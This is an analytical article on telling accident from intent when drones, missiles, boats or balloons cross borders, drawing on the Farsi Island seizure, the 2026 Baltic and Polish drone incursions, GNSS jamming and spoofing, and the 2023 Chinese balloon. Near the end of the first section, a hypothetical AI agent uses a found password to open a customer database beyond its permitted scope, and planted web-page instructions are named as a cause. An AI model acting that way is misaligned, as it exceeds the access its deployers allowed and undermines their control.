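# Telling Accident from Intent When a Drone, Balloon or AI Agent Crosses a Forbidden Boundary

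## What has to be decided when an uncrewed system crosses a border

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, boat, balloon or missile with nobody aboard. Some follow a route that their owners load before launch, some are steered by radio, and some use onboard software to choose part of their course. A crossing occurs when one of them enters territory, airspace, waters or a computer network without permission. Crossings have become common along the edges of the war in Ukraine. Drones entered Poland in September 2025, and missiles fell there in November 2026. Crossings also happen elsewhere, such as when a Chinese balloon passed over the United States in 2023. The affected government has to judge whether the machine strayed, whether somebody pushed it off course, or whether somebody sent it across deliberately.

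If there is a crew, the government whose border was crossed can question them. On 12 January 2016 two US Navy patrol boats with ten sailors entered Iranian waters off Farsi Island in the Persian Gulf, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards seized them. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reconstructed the episode from confidential navy documents. An Iranian questioned the lieutenant in charge, David Nartker, and refused to believe that such small boats were crossing the Gulf without a mother ship, although they were. Iran released the sailors the next day. In a statement quoted by The New Daily (2016), the Guards said "technical investigations" had shown that the entry was inadvertent. Iran had ten witnesses, two intact boats and an apology on camera, although questioning a crew does not guarantee the truth.

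Investigators of a drone incursion can examine the drone's path, any wreckage, and any statement from its owner. On the night of 23 November 2026, during a Russian air attack on western Ukraine, a drone flew about 20 kilometres into eastern Poland, turned before it reached the city of Chełm, and left after eight or nine minutes, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosyjski dron latał nad Polską 9 minut. Dlaczego wojsko go nie zestrzeliło?* (2026). It left no wreckage to examine. The military's spokesman thought it was a Russian jet drone because of its speed. The deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, found it hard to imagine that the incursion was accidental and said the ministry assumed it was intentional. He had no information on whether the drone was armed or on a reconnaissance flight, or on what happened to it afterwards.

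### Four questions that people run together

Zalewski's answer covered several matters at once, and they are worth pulling apart:

1. Whose system was it?
2. Did anyone order the crossing?
3. What was the mission?
4. What did the operator do once the system was astray?

Who owns a drone, what its mission was and whether anyone ordered it across the border have to be decided separately. A Russian drone can cross without a Russian decision, and an armed drone can cross without attacking the country it enters. On 7 May 2026, three drones flew into Latvia from Russia, and one exploded at an oil storage site 40 kilometres from the border. Latvia protested to Moscow, but the drones were Ukrainian. Just Security's legal analysis, *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, recounts that they were on their way to targets in Russia. Most reports blame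 Russian spoofing, which means sending false navigation signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position. The other possible cause is jamming, which drowns out navigation or control signals with radio noise. Three days after the crossings, Ukraine's foreign minister publicly blamed Russia for diverting the drones. The owner was therefore a friendly state, the mission was to destroy something in a different country, and on the usual account nobody in Ukraine ordered the crossing.

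A hostile mission doesn't prove that a crossing was deliberate either. The boats that strayed off Farsi Island were bound for Bahrain, where the National Security Agency was to load them with listening equipment for an operation called Radio Creep. An Iranian officer who learned of this would have had good reason to suspect that the intrusion was part of the spying, but the boats strayed because Nartker had taken a short cut to a refuelling point. Conversely, someone can deliberately send a drone across a border with only a thermometer aboard.

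What the operator did afterwards looks like the most telling of the four, but it can mislead badly. At 3:42 that afternoon, a crew member on the US Coast Guard ship waiting to refuel the boats plotted their position, and the ship warned the base in Bahrain that they were heading into Iranian waters. A sailor there logged the warning, but ProPublica found no sign that anyone passed it on. To an outsider, a navy that knows its boats are entering Iran and does nothing appears to want them there. Secretary of State John Kerry later told his Iranian counterpart that the cause was a mechanical failure. He was right that it was an accident but wrong about the cause, which sources for USNI News (2016) said was human error. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a government might keep quiet out of either guilt or embarrassment. DeCamp (2026) noted in *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian Kh-101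 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland* that Russian officials had said nothing two days after the missiles fell on 20 November 2026.

Even the owner of a craft may remain unknown. After a drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November 2026, the Latvian military did not identify its origin or say whether anyone had destroyed it, according to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*. First identifications can also change. Poland's defence minister described the objects of 20 November as two missiles and a drone, but prosecutors later examined the debris and found three missiles. This is one reason why people who see a drone are advised to report what they can observe, such as size, lights and flight path, and leave out speculation about intent, origin or capability. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles,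 passes on this advice.

### Four kinds of crossing

The second question, whether anyone ordered the crossing, needs finer answers than yes or no.

| Kind | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate crossing | The operator or a superior ordered it or aimed at it. | A colonel sends a drone ten kilometres over the border to photograph a radar station. |
| Reckless crossing | Nobody aimed at it, but the operator knew the risk and accepted it. | A crew launches beside the border in a gale, having lost two drones across it that week. |
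| Accidental crossing | Nobody aimed at it or knowingly risked it. | A compass fails on a calm day and a survey drone flies north instead of south. |
| Induced crossing | A third party caused it, for example by jamming, spoofing or a hit from air defences. | False satellite signals from a hostile transmitter lead a cargo drone into the next country. |

None of these is the same as a deviation, which is the difference between a system's instructions and what it did. There may be no deviation in a deliberate crossing, or in an accidental one where somebody typed in the wrong coordinates and the drone flew to them as instructed.

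"Deliberate", "reckless" and "accidental" describe the operator's state of mind, while "induced" describes a cause. A crossing can therefore be both induced and reckless, as when an operator sends a drone past a transmitter that has already diverted others. The third party that diverts a drone can also act deliberately, recklessly or accidentally. In the Latvian case, the lawyers in Just Security leave open whether Russia steered the drones into Latvia or only defended itself and let them go wherever they went. But Ukrainian drones had already strayed into the Baltic states in March, so the lawyers argue that by May Russian operators must at least have been aware of the risk. The Ukrainian planners could be said to have been aware of it too.

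The line between reckless and accidental crossings is the hardest to draw from outside, because both can leave the same path and wreckage and differ only in what somebody knew beforehand. Before the Farsi voyage, several officers had warned that the crews had neither the boats nor the training for a 260-mile trip. The commodore above them, Kyle Moses, thought the officers "overly cautious". The crossing was an accident on Nartker's part, but one could argue that Moses came closer to recklessness. The warnings were about the trip as a whole, though, and nobody seems to have singled out Iranian waters.

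### Whose intent

That disagreement between two ranks is a general problem. Intent can sit in the plan loaded into the machine, or with the operator, a commander or a government, and these can differ. (A plan has no intentions, of course, but it is often what people mean when they say that a drone was "meant" to go somewhere.)

Nartker had about two hours of formal training on the patrol boats' mapping program. When the refuelling point moved, Nartker used the program to draw a straight line to the new spot, with the view zoomed out so far that nothing on the way looked alarming. The line took the boats into Iranian waters. If the Guards had recovered only the computer, they would have found a course that someone had plotted into Iran. But Nartker had no wish to go there, and the fleet's planned route ran down the middle of the Gulf. The US government was days away from putting a nuclear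 agreement with Iran into effect and could hardly have wanted an incident.

The people who order a crossing can also intend it when the person who carries it out does not. A government might tell its air force only to find out how quickly a neighbour reacts. A regional commander turns this into a flight over the border, and the soldier who enters the coordinates may not know where the border runs. "They did it on purpose" is then true of the commander, roughly true of the government and false of a soldier who didn't know. Public argument rarely makes these distinctions. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the missiles of 20 November probably an intentional provocation, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). President Trump called them a "mistake", according to a Washington Post headline listed in Semblen's *Missiles and drone land in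 Poland*. From those words alone, we can't tell whether the two leaders disagreed about the launch crews' orders or about what the Kremlin wanted.

### What "autonomous" adds

A system is autonomous to the extent that software, rather than a person, selects its actions from moment to moment. It can therefore do something that looks purposeful but that nobody ordered. According to *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, an autonomous system may follow its programming without malfunctioning and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a human in the same place. The report adds that an adversary watching the system cannot tell whether the act matches any human's intention.

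Just Security raises the possibility that Russian jamming cut a drone off from its operator, and that its onboard AI then continued the attack and mistook a Latvian oil terminal for a similar-looking Russian one. This is conjecture. If it is right, a precise hit on a valuable target, which most people would take as strong evidence of intent, resulted from an image-matching error that neither side wanted.

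People can also fill gaps in their orders. CNAS gives the example of "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Nartker did something similar when the Guards closed in. The lieutenant considered shooting a way out, but decided that the president, as the highest commander, would not want a war over a mistake. In 2021 CNAS wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand guidance that broad. AI models have since become much better at it, which may reduce unwanted acts but does little to help the observer across the border, who still sees only the act.

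Autonomy also makes the operator's conduct weaker evidence of intent. Militaries use it partly so that a drone can keep operating without a radio link, but without a link the operator cannot call the drone back. If a drone flies on after its owner has apologised, the owner may have no way to recall it.

Some writing on AI defines "accident" more narrowly than the table does. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word for malfunctions. It uses "inadvertent escalation" when leaders or operators use a system inappropriately, and "unintentional conflict" when uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour distorts the signals between states. Under the table's definitions, a crossing can be accidental even if the software worked exactly as designed.

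### The two errors

A government that must act before it knows the answer can treat an accident as an attack, or an attack as an accident.

The first error can kill people quickly. Shoker and colleagues point to airliners that militaries have shot down by mistake and false alarms that nearly set off a nuclear exchange. Vice Admiral Kevin Donegan, who commanded the US fleet in the Gulf during the Farsi affair, told ProPublica that miscalculation was the biggest worry, because an event that one side thinks minor can push the other into a response that widens the conflict. Machines may make such escalation more likely. A separate article in Just Security on signalling and AI cites research suggesting that national security experts forgive human errors more readily than errors by AI-directed systems, apparently because they want to punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine. A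 government that truthfully blames its software might therefore fail to ease tensions.

The second error, treating a deliberate crossing as an accident, does its harm more slowly. If attacks pass as mishaps, the sender can try a bigger one. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia sent the missiles of 20 November into Poland deliberately, to deter support for Ukraine and test NATO's response. It warned that NATO risks raising its threshold for responding, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks as Russian Kh-101 missile fall* (2026). James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, similarly complained to USNI News that Washington, by barely protesting when Iran seized the boats in the Farsi Island incident, had taught other countries to expect no reaction.

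In elementary decision theory, how certain a government must be before it treats a crossing as an attack depends on the harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the crossing was deliberate, *A* the harm from treating an accident as an attack, and *B* the harm from treating an attack as an accident. Responding as if to an attack has the lower expected harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). Suppose that bombing an innocent neighbour would be nine times as bad as letting an attack pass. Then *p* has to exceed 0.9. For a diplomatic protest, where a wrongful accusation might do a third of the harm of a wrongful silence, *p* only has to exceed 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same evidence can justify a protest and fall far short of justifying a strike. Two allies who agree about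 the evidence can also disagree about the response if they weigh the harms differently.

The decision to shoot an intruder down is partly separate from the question of intent, because a defender needs to know that the object is dangerous but can work out later whether anyone meant it to cross. Zalewski said that Poland treats everything that flies into its airspace as a threat that may be armed. Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft kills no crew, but it can cause damage on the ground. On the night of 23 November, Polish commanders had permission to fire but held back for fear of such damage, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine* (2026). Earlier that month, NATO jets followed a drone that had entered Lithuania from Belarus, held fire near the city of Kaunas, and later tried twice to destroy it and failed. Daily Baltic's *NATO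 jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reported that fragments of one of their missiles were found in a rural district. A military official thought the drone might have strayed during a Ukrainian attack on Russia. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argues that shooting down approaching missiles and drones while they are still over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defence. On 1 December 2026, NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said that the allies had no consensus on this.

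### Boundaries without a map

The same terms apply to an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps toward a goal. Its boundary is its permitted scope, meaning the files, accounts, machines and websites that the people who deployed it have allowed it to use. That scope may be defined only by a sentence in an instruction, which makes it much vaguer than a coastline. Suppose a company sets an agent to repair one program, and the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to open the customer database. The agent's owner is known and its mission was harmless, but it is still unclear whether anyone ordered the entry and what the company did when it found out. The crossing was deliberate if the user asked for the database, reckless if the company knew that its agents tend to use any password they find and still left this one accessible, accidental if nobody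 intended the entry or knowingly risked it, and induced if an outsider planted an instruction in a web page that the agent read. With an agent, unlike with the patrol boats, investigators can also look for intent in the model itself, whose behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming.

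## How drones go off course and what trace each cause leaves

An uncrewed vehicle steers by an estimate of its own position, and it usually goes astray because that estimate is wrong. A typical long-range drone finds its way like this:

1. Before launch, the operator loads a list of waypoints, which are coordinates for the drone to pass through in order.
2. In flight, a receiver computes the drone's position from satellite navigation, or GNSS, of which the American GPS is the best-known system. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. From the arrival times of at least four signals, the receiver works out its latitude, longitude and height, and the error of its own clock.
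3. Inertial sensors fill the gaps between satellite fixes. Accelerometers measure changes of speed and gyroscopes measure rotation. By adding these up, the computer estimates how far and in which direction the drone has moved since its last known position. Many drones also have a compass and an airspeed sensor.
4. The autopilot combines all this, works out the bearing to the next waypoint and moves the control surfaces to fly it. Once the estimated position is close enough to the waypoint, the autopilot turns to the next one.
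5. A control link, by radio, mobile network or satellite, may let an operator intervene. If the link fails, the drone does whatever its owners chose beforehand: fly home, circle, land or carry on.

Drones built for one-way attacks often fly without a link.

### How each part fails

The simplest fault is an error in the flight plan, such as two swapped digits in a waypoint. A wrong setting can also send an aircraft off course. In 1983, the autopilot on Korean Air Lines flight 007 held a constant heading instead of following the programmed route, probably because of a wrong setting, and a Soviet fighter shot the airliner down.

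Position errors from inertial sensors build up gradually. An accelerometer that reads slightly high adds a little false speed every second, which accumulates into false distance. If the acceleration error is a constant *b*, the position error after a time *t* is about ½*bt*². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Over longer flights other effects slow this growth, so makers of good systems quote an average drift per hour. This is around one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) for an airliner's system and many times more for cheap sensors.

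Suppose a drone is flying north, 30 kilometres east of a border that also runs north, when it loses satellite navigation. If its position error grows by 1.85 kilometres per hour, it will be 1.9 kilometres off course after one hour and 5.6 after three, too little to reach the border. At an invented rate of 15 kilometres per hour for a cheaper system, the error is 15 kilometres after one hour and 45 after three. If all of that drift is westward, the drone crosses the border after two hours. But drift can go in any direction, and after three hours the drone is over the border only if it has drifted within 48 degrees of due west. That range covers about 27% of all directions, so most drones with this fault would never appear in the neighbour's count.

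Wind can push a drone further off course than sensor errors can. An autopilot left with only a compass and an airspeed reading can't detect wind. If it has not allowed for a wind of ten metres per second, the drone will drift 36 kilometres in an hour.

Jamming works because satellite signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. A ten-watt jammer's signal will be more than a thousand times stronger than a satellite's at a receiver 100 kilometres away with a clear line of sight. Receivers can pick the satellites' coded signals out of a good deal of noise, but beyond some level they stop reporting a position. Although the noise doesn't push the drone in any direction, the autopilot then has to navigate by inertial sensors and a compass, and its position errors grow over time.

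Spoofing actively misdirects a drone with false signals, and the drone moves in the opposite direction to the false shift. If the signals place it ten kilometres east of its true position, the autopilot corrects by flying ten kilometres west. In the crude version, every receiver in range computes the same fixed position, such as an airport. A simple autopilot then keeps computing the same bearing to its next waypoint and may hold that course until the fuel runs out. The drone can therefore enter a country nobody chose, on a straight track that looks deliberate.

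A careful spoofer first sends signals that match the drone's true position, then slowly moves the false position away from it, so that software comparing the satellite fixes with the inertial sensors detects no conflict. To do this, the spoofer has to track the drone and know roughly where it is going.

| Cause | Track seen from outside | What the vehicle's own log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong waypoints | Straight legs and clean turns, leading to the wrong place | Recorded positions match both the real track and the loaded plan |
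| Inertial drift | A slow slide away from the route that grows by the hour | A smooth path near the planned route, with no satellite fixes to check it |
| Jamming | Normal flight, then slow drift, often downwind; perhaps a correction when reception returns | Noise rises, satellites drop out and the autopilot falls back on inertial sensors |
| Crude spoofing | An abrupt turn, then wandering or a straight line until the fuel runs out | Strong signals, but a position that jumps by kilometres |
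| Gradual spoofing | A gentle curve that looks much like drift | A position on the planned route, with a small, persistent disagreement between satellite and inertial data |
| Loss of link | Circling, a direct flight home, a landing or no change, depending on the settings | Link strength falls to nothing and the preset response starts, while the position stays accurate |
| Physical damage | Sudden loss of height or speed, a spiral or a constant turn to one side | A jolt, then engine failure or control surfaces at their limits, with a correct position |

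A sudden jump of many kilometres can occur only in the drone's computed position. Someone tracking the drone by the position it transmits would see that jump, while a radar operator would see the drone turn. A spoofed drone's log may show a flawless flight to a Russian oil terminal even though the drone crashed in a Latvian field, so investigators need to compare the last recorded position with the crash site.

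Defenders seldom have a drone's whole track. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) that the country's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. But even a partial track can rule out some causes. RBC-Ukraine reported that in early May 2026 drones entered Finland from the south, flew along the Russian border for some time, then turned east and left. Drift alone is unlikely to produce that turn. It looks more like an autopilot following its waypoints, on a route that was either displaced as a whole or planned very close to Finland.

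### The stray drones of 2026

In 2026 Ukraine repeatedly attacked Primorsk and Ust-Luga, Russian oil-exporting ports on the Gulf of Finland. The route from Ukraine passes close to Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland. Stray Ukrainian drones had been rare in the Baltic states before these attacks. On 23 March one crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania, undetected by radar. Two days later another fell at Dobročina in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Russian electronic warfare, such as jamming or spoofing, was the likely cause in all three cases, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026).

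Drones also entered Finland on 29 March, and investigators eventually examined four, found near Kouvola, Luumäki, Parikkala and Iitti. A fighter pilot had identified one in flight as an AN-196, a Ukrainian strike drone, but it was a Chaika, a decoy with a very similar shape, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026). Ukraine apologised within a day. Foreign ministry spokesman Heorhii Tykhyi said that no Ukrainian drone had been directed at Finland and that Russian jamming was the most likely cause, according to European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises to Finland over drone incident* (2026).

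The explosion at the oil store in Rēzekne, Latvia, on 7 May damaged four empty tanks and led to the fall of the governing coalition. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said anti-drone systems had not arrived fast enough, and the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned on 10 May. His party then withdrew its support, and Siliņa resigned on 14 May, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). The next day, Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people in and around Helsinki to stay indoors and halted flights at the capital's airport. The armed forces later said nothing had entered Finnish airspace, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

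On 19 May a Romanian fighter on NATO's air patrol shot down a drone that had flown into Estonia from Russia about 15 minutes earlier. Estonia's military said Russia was jamming and spoofing at the time. Hallam (2026) reported in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* that Tykhyi apologised again, and this time accused Russia of redirecting the drones on purpose. A day later Lithuanian members of parliament took shelter underground while a drone approached Vilnius.

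The incursions continued through the second half of the year. On 14 August an Italian fighter shot down a drone over Latvia, which the Latvian military identified as Ukrainian six days later. It came from Belarus, very likely because of Russian electronic warfare, according to Lrytas' *Latvija* (2026). On 1 September Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border during an attack on the Leningrad region. One flew towards the border city of Narva and turned back before reaching it, and half an hour later another entered the south-east of the country (Myronyshena, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, 2026). A drone that probably entered Latvia on 18 October was not found until 24 October (Костенко, *У Латвії виявили уламки військового дрона*, 2026).

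At least one of the intruders was probably Russian. Latvia's military studied the flight paths of two drones that arrived in early November, along with sensor data from the interceptors it had sent after them. It concluded that the drone that turned back to Russia on 1 November was probably a Geran, a Russian attack drone, and that the one that crashed two days later was probably Ukrainian, Nasz Dziennik's *Łotwa* (2026) reported. The explosion residents heard on the first night came from the Latvian interceptor, which destroyed itself to avoid chasing its target into Russia.

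On the night of 11 November, a drone reached Krabi, in southern Estonia, after flying over Lithuania and Latvia. Three weeks later, Herem said nobody had a confirmed explanation. Finland suspected a five-minute airspace violation over the eastern Gulf of Finland the same night, according to Demokraatti's *Ministeriö* (2026).

By the start of December, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace, on 12 separate days, and six had fallen on its territory. Herem listed route-setting mistakes, technical errors, electronic interference and hits by Russian air defences as possible causes, and saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it had not planned routes through Estonia. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in the same period. Even if it sent only 2,000, about 2% entered Estonia. That small share fits error and interference well, although it could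 also include a few deliberate short cuts. Herem added that nothing in the surviving parts of the drones contradicted Ukraine, but this is weaker support if little survived.

### Were the Baltic states letting them through?

Russia accuses the Baltic states of helping Ukraine carry out drone attacks. In May, its ambassador told the UN Security Council that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and other Baltic states, and its foreign intelligence service said Latvia had agreed. On 23 November, according to *МИД РФ* (Теляшев, 2026) on the Russian state news site Vesti, the Russian foreign ministry told an Estonian diplomat that Estonia was secretly opening its airspace to Ukrainian attacks and that this risked a direct military clash. The ministry said it had evidence. All three Baltic governments deny the accusation, and in May Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, knew of no independent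 confirmation.

*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls the accusation implausible because a NATO member couldn't make such an arrangement without its allies' consent. That argument is weak, because a government making a secret deal would be unlikely to ask for consent. The conduct of the Baltic states is better evidence against the accusation. Estonian officials complained to Kyiv and said they expected it to control its drones better, as Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reported, and NATO fighters shot down some of the drones that Estonia and Latvia had supposedly invited. Russia could most plausibly cite the flight to Krabi, which crossed two other Baltic states, but a single unexplained track is weak evidence of a standing arrangement among governments.

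A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the Baltic border, on the Russian side, because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said it chose routes to minimise the danger to its allies. If the Swedish source is right, the crossings were reckless as well as induced. Major General Pekka Turunen, head of Finnish Defence Intelligence, had warned in Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war* that the more Ukraine struck near the Gulf, the more likely a drone relying on GPS was to end up in Finland.

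### The naval drone at Constanța

Jamming can also send a boat off course. On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone, an uncrewed boat carrying explosives, blew itself up near an oil terminal in the Romanian port of Constanța. Ukraine confirmed that the boat was its own and said that Russian jamming had caused the loss of control and knocked it off course (Coca-Constantinescu, 2026). *Romania dispatch* adds that the law of armed conflict has no settled answer on who is responsible in such a case.

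Ukraine gained nothing by admitting ownership, so the admission is easy to believe. The jamming claim is more convenient for Ukraine, and it is vague. "Jamming" could mean that the boat lost its satellite position or that its operator lost the control link, and operators commonly steer attack boats by live video. An aircraft without guidance comes down when its fuel runs out, but a boat can drift for days with a live charge. Designers may therefore set a boat to destroy itself after a long loss of contact, partly to keep it out of enemy hands. If that happened at Constanța, an explosion beside an oil terminal would look like a successful attack even though a timer had set it off. This is a guess, but the boat's settings would confirm or refute it.

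### Knocked off course or steered

Interference that steers a drone into a third country would be much stronger evidence of Russian intent than interference that merely disorients it. Russia is under nightly attack, so it has an ordinary reason to jam everything around its oil ports, but steering a drone into Latvia would require someone to intend for it to go there.

Ukraine's foreign minister alleged after the crossings of 7 May that Russia was deliberately steering Ukrainian drones off course. Tykhyi told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence about the practice, though his quoted remarks gave no details. In March the ministry had mentioned only jamming, which it called the most likely cause. Asta Skaisgirytė, an adviser to Lithuania's president, thought deliberate redirection was possible. Russia would also have a motive, since stray drones cause friction between Ukraine and its allies,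 and Tykhyi linked the diversions to a Russian propaganda campaign.

Press reports have gone further than investigators in saying where the jamming came from. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* reports on an investigation by The Telegraph, a British newspaper, which traced the jamming and spoofing to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. When Finland closed its inquiry in September, 24 Канал's *У Фінляндії завершили розслідування щодо українських дронів, які залітали на територію країни* (2026) likewise reported that jamming from Kaliningrad had caught the drones and redirected them west. The Finnish Border Guard, as quoted by Lehto (2026) in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, blamed the weather and strong jamming "detected in the eastern Gulf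 of Finland", but did not say that jamming from Kaliningrad had redirected the drones.

Kaliningrad is also an unlikely source of the interference over the Gulf. The eastern Gulf is some 700 kilometres away, and signals at satellite-navigation frequencies travel in nearly straight lines. Because the Earth curves, a ground transmitter in Kaliningrad could not normally reach a drone there unless the drone was flying more than 20 kilometres up. The source is more likely to be much closer to the ports.

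The Finnish inquiry is the most careful account of any of these crossings, and it supports disorientation as the cause. Police and border guards had four similar drones, all carrying explosives, and records of jamming at the time. The wind was blowing almost from due south, according to *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs*, and Finland lies north of the ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. A drone flying up from Ukraine without satellite fixes would have had the wind behind it and been further north than its autopilot computed. Wind alone doesn't explain the drift, because Kouvola is also well to the west of both ports. But the four places are spread over more than 150 kilometres, as one would expect if the drones had lost their position, whereas somebody steering them could presumably have kept them closer together.

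The pattern of the interference also suggests a defensive purpose. According to Ukrainska Pravda (2024), it grew stronger in January 2024, when Ukraine began attacking Russian energy sites with drones, and Traficom, Finland's communications regulator, thought it was most likely a side effect of Russia protecting itself. Estonia disagreed and called it a hybrid attack, meaning hostile action short of open war. By spring 2026, aircraft over southern and central Finland were meeting interference around the clock, according to Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026). Constant noise is useful for defending an area but not for guiding a particular drone, although Russia could do both. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung judges that Russia can occasionally interfere with a drone in flight but that claims of systematic takeover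 are "likely exaggerated".

A receiver on the ground or in a patrolling aircraft could provide better evidence of steering by recording the false signals. If the false position moved away from a drone's true position at the right speed, and changed as the drone turned, somebody was guiding that drone. An intercepted order would be even stronger evidence. Without either, disorientation explains the Finnish crossings well enough. Deliberate steering remains possible for some of the other crossings, and Ukraine has asserted it but not publicly demonstrated it.

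## Balloons and the question of who steered

A drone with a wrong position estimate still flies towards its next waypoint, while a free balloon drifts at the speed and in the direction of the wind at its height. The balloon's operator steers mainly by moving it up or down into a different wind.

StratoCat's *Weekly Balloon News #11* (2023) describes two types of high-altitude balloon. One, the zero-pressure balloon, is open at the bottom. Its operator vents gas to bring it down and drops ballast to send it up, until the gas or the ballast runs out. Adamkiewicz and Sushko (2026), in *Skysail*, put the ballast needed to turn a descent into a climb at about 35 grams, so a balloon carrying a kilogram can do this around thirty times.

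A superpressure balloon is sealed and keeps a fixed volume. It floats at the height where that volume of air weighs as much as the whole balloon, including the gas inside. Some models have a compressor that pumps outside air into an inner bag, which makes the balloon heavier, so it sinks into denser air. At these heights, if the total mass rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, the balloon sinks by about 6.3 kilometres × ln(*m*₂/*m*₁). Adding 10% more mass lowers it by about 600 metres.

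A small change in height can considerably change a balloon's path. Adamkiewicz and Sushko found from 8,006 balloon profiles that winds 500 metres apart vertically typically differed by 2.6 metres per second at heights between 2 and 10 kilometres. At that rate, two balloons 500 metres apart in height would separate by about 225 kilometres in a day.

But the operator can use only the winds available. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 two-day flights near the equator in which software tried to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a point. The paper's own controller kept the balloon in range 39% of the time, and Google's 32%. The equator is the favourable case because opposing winds lie above one another there for months at a time, while such variety is less reliable elsewhere, according to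 Osprey's *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*. StratoCat reports a calculation by Rodger Farley, a former NASA engineer, that a pair of propellers could push a large balloon at one or two metres per second. That is 90 to 170 kilometres a day, enough to change a balloon's path but not to fly against a strong wind.

Drift does cause accidental crossings, but it is also a ready excuse. An operator who wants a balloon over a particular country launches it upwind on a day with suitable weather, and can then truthfully say that the wind carried it.

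### Reconstructing a path

Investigators can work out how much of a balloon's track needs an explanation other than wind:

1. They collect the fixed points, such as the launch site, radar contacts, dated photographs and satellite images.
2. They estimate the balloon's height at each point.
3. Starting from the launch, they move an imaginary balloon along with the recorded winds in short time steps, and repeat this for several heights.
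4. They compare the computed tracks with the real one.

If the winds at one constant height reproduce the balloon's track, drift is enough to explain it. If only a sequence of heights does, the balloon rose or sank on the way, either because someone controlled it or because it leaked or its gas cooled at night. If no height or sequence of heights fits, the difference comes from propellers or from errors in the wind data. For instance, a balloon found 170 kilometres south of its computed position after a day had an unexplained southward speed that averaged about two metres per second, which propellers could supply.

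The wind data are often too rough for such a fine judgement. When the Chinese balloon was over Kansas City in February 2023, the meteorologist Dan Satterfield ran HYSPLIT, a drift model from the US weather agency NOAA. It predicted that the balloon would cross the coast just north of Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, and *Going Viral Is A Pain* (Satterfield, 2023) reports that it did. A reader who ran the same simulation also got paths to Jacksonville, Florida, and Norfolk, Virginia, nearly 900 kilometres apart, because the result depends heavily on the assumed height. The successful forecast is good evidence against powerful steering, but propellers could have moved the balloon 100 kilometres sideways that day without anyone being able to tell from the model.

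### The Chinese balloon of 2023

US agencies watched the balloon lift off from Hainan, an island off southern China, nearly a week before it reached American airspace. Its course would have taken it over Guam, a US territory with large military bases, according to officials quoted in a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2023). An official quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Downed Chinese balloon aimed for Guam but was blown off course* also named Hawaii. The Washington Post's wind modelling shows the balloon drifting due east, probably between Taiwan and the Philippines. Around 24 January, about 1,600 kilometres south of Japan, it sped up and veered north. A strong cold front had pushed the jet stream southwards, and the high-altitude winds probably carried the balloon with them.

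The balloon reached Alaska on 28 January, crossed Canada and re-entered the United States over Idaho on 31 January. The next day people saw it over Montana, where the Air Force keeps nuclear missiles in silos. On 2 February the Pentagon said it had "very high confidence" that China was using the balloon to collect information from sensitive sites.

China's foreign ministry responded the following day. In a statement quoted by GBH, it said the craft was a civilian airship used mainly for meteorological research, and that westerly winds and "limited self-steering capability" had taken it far off its planned course. The ministry expressed regret and cited force majeure, an event beyond anyone's control. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a visit to Beijing. On 4 February, an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina, once falling debris could no longer hit anyone on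 the ground.

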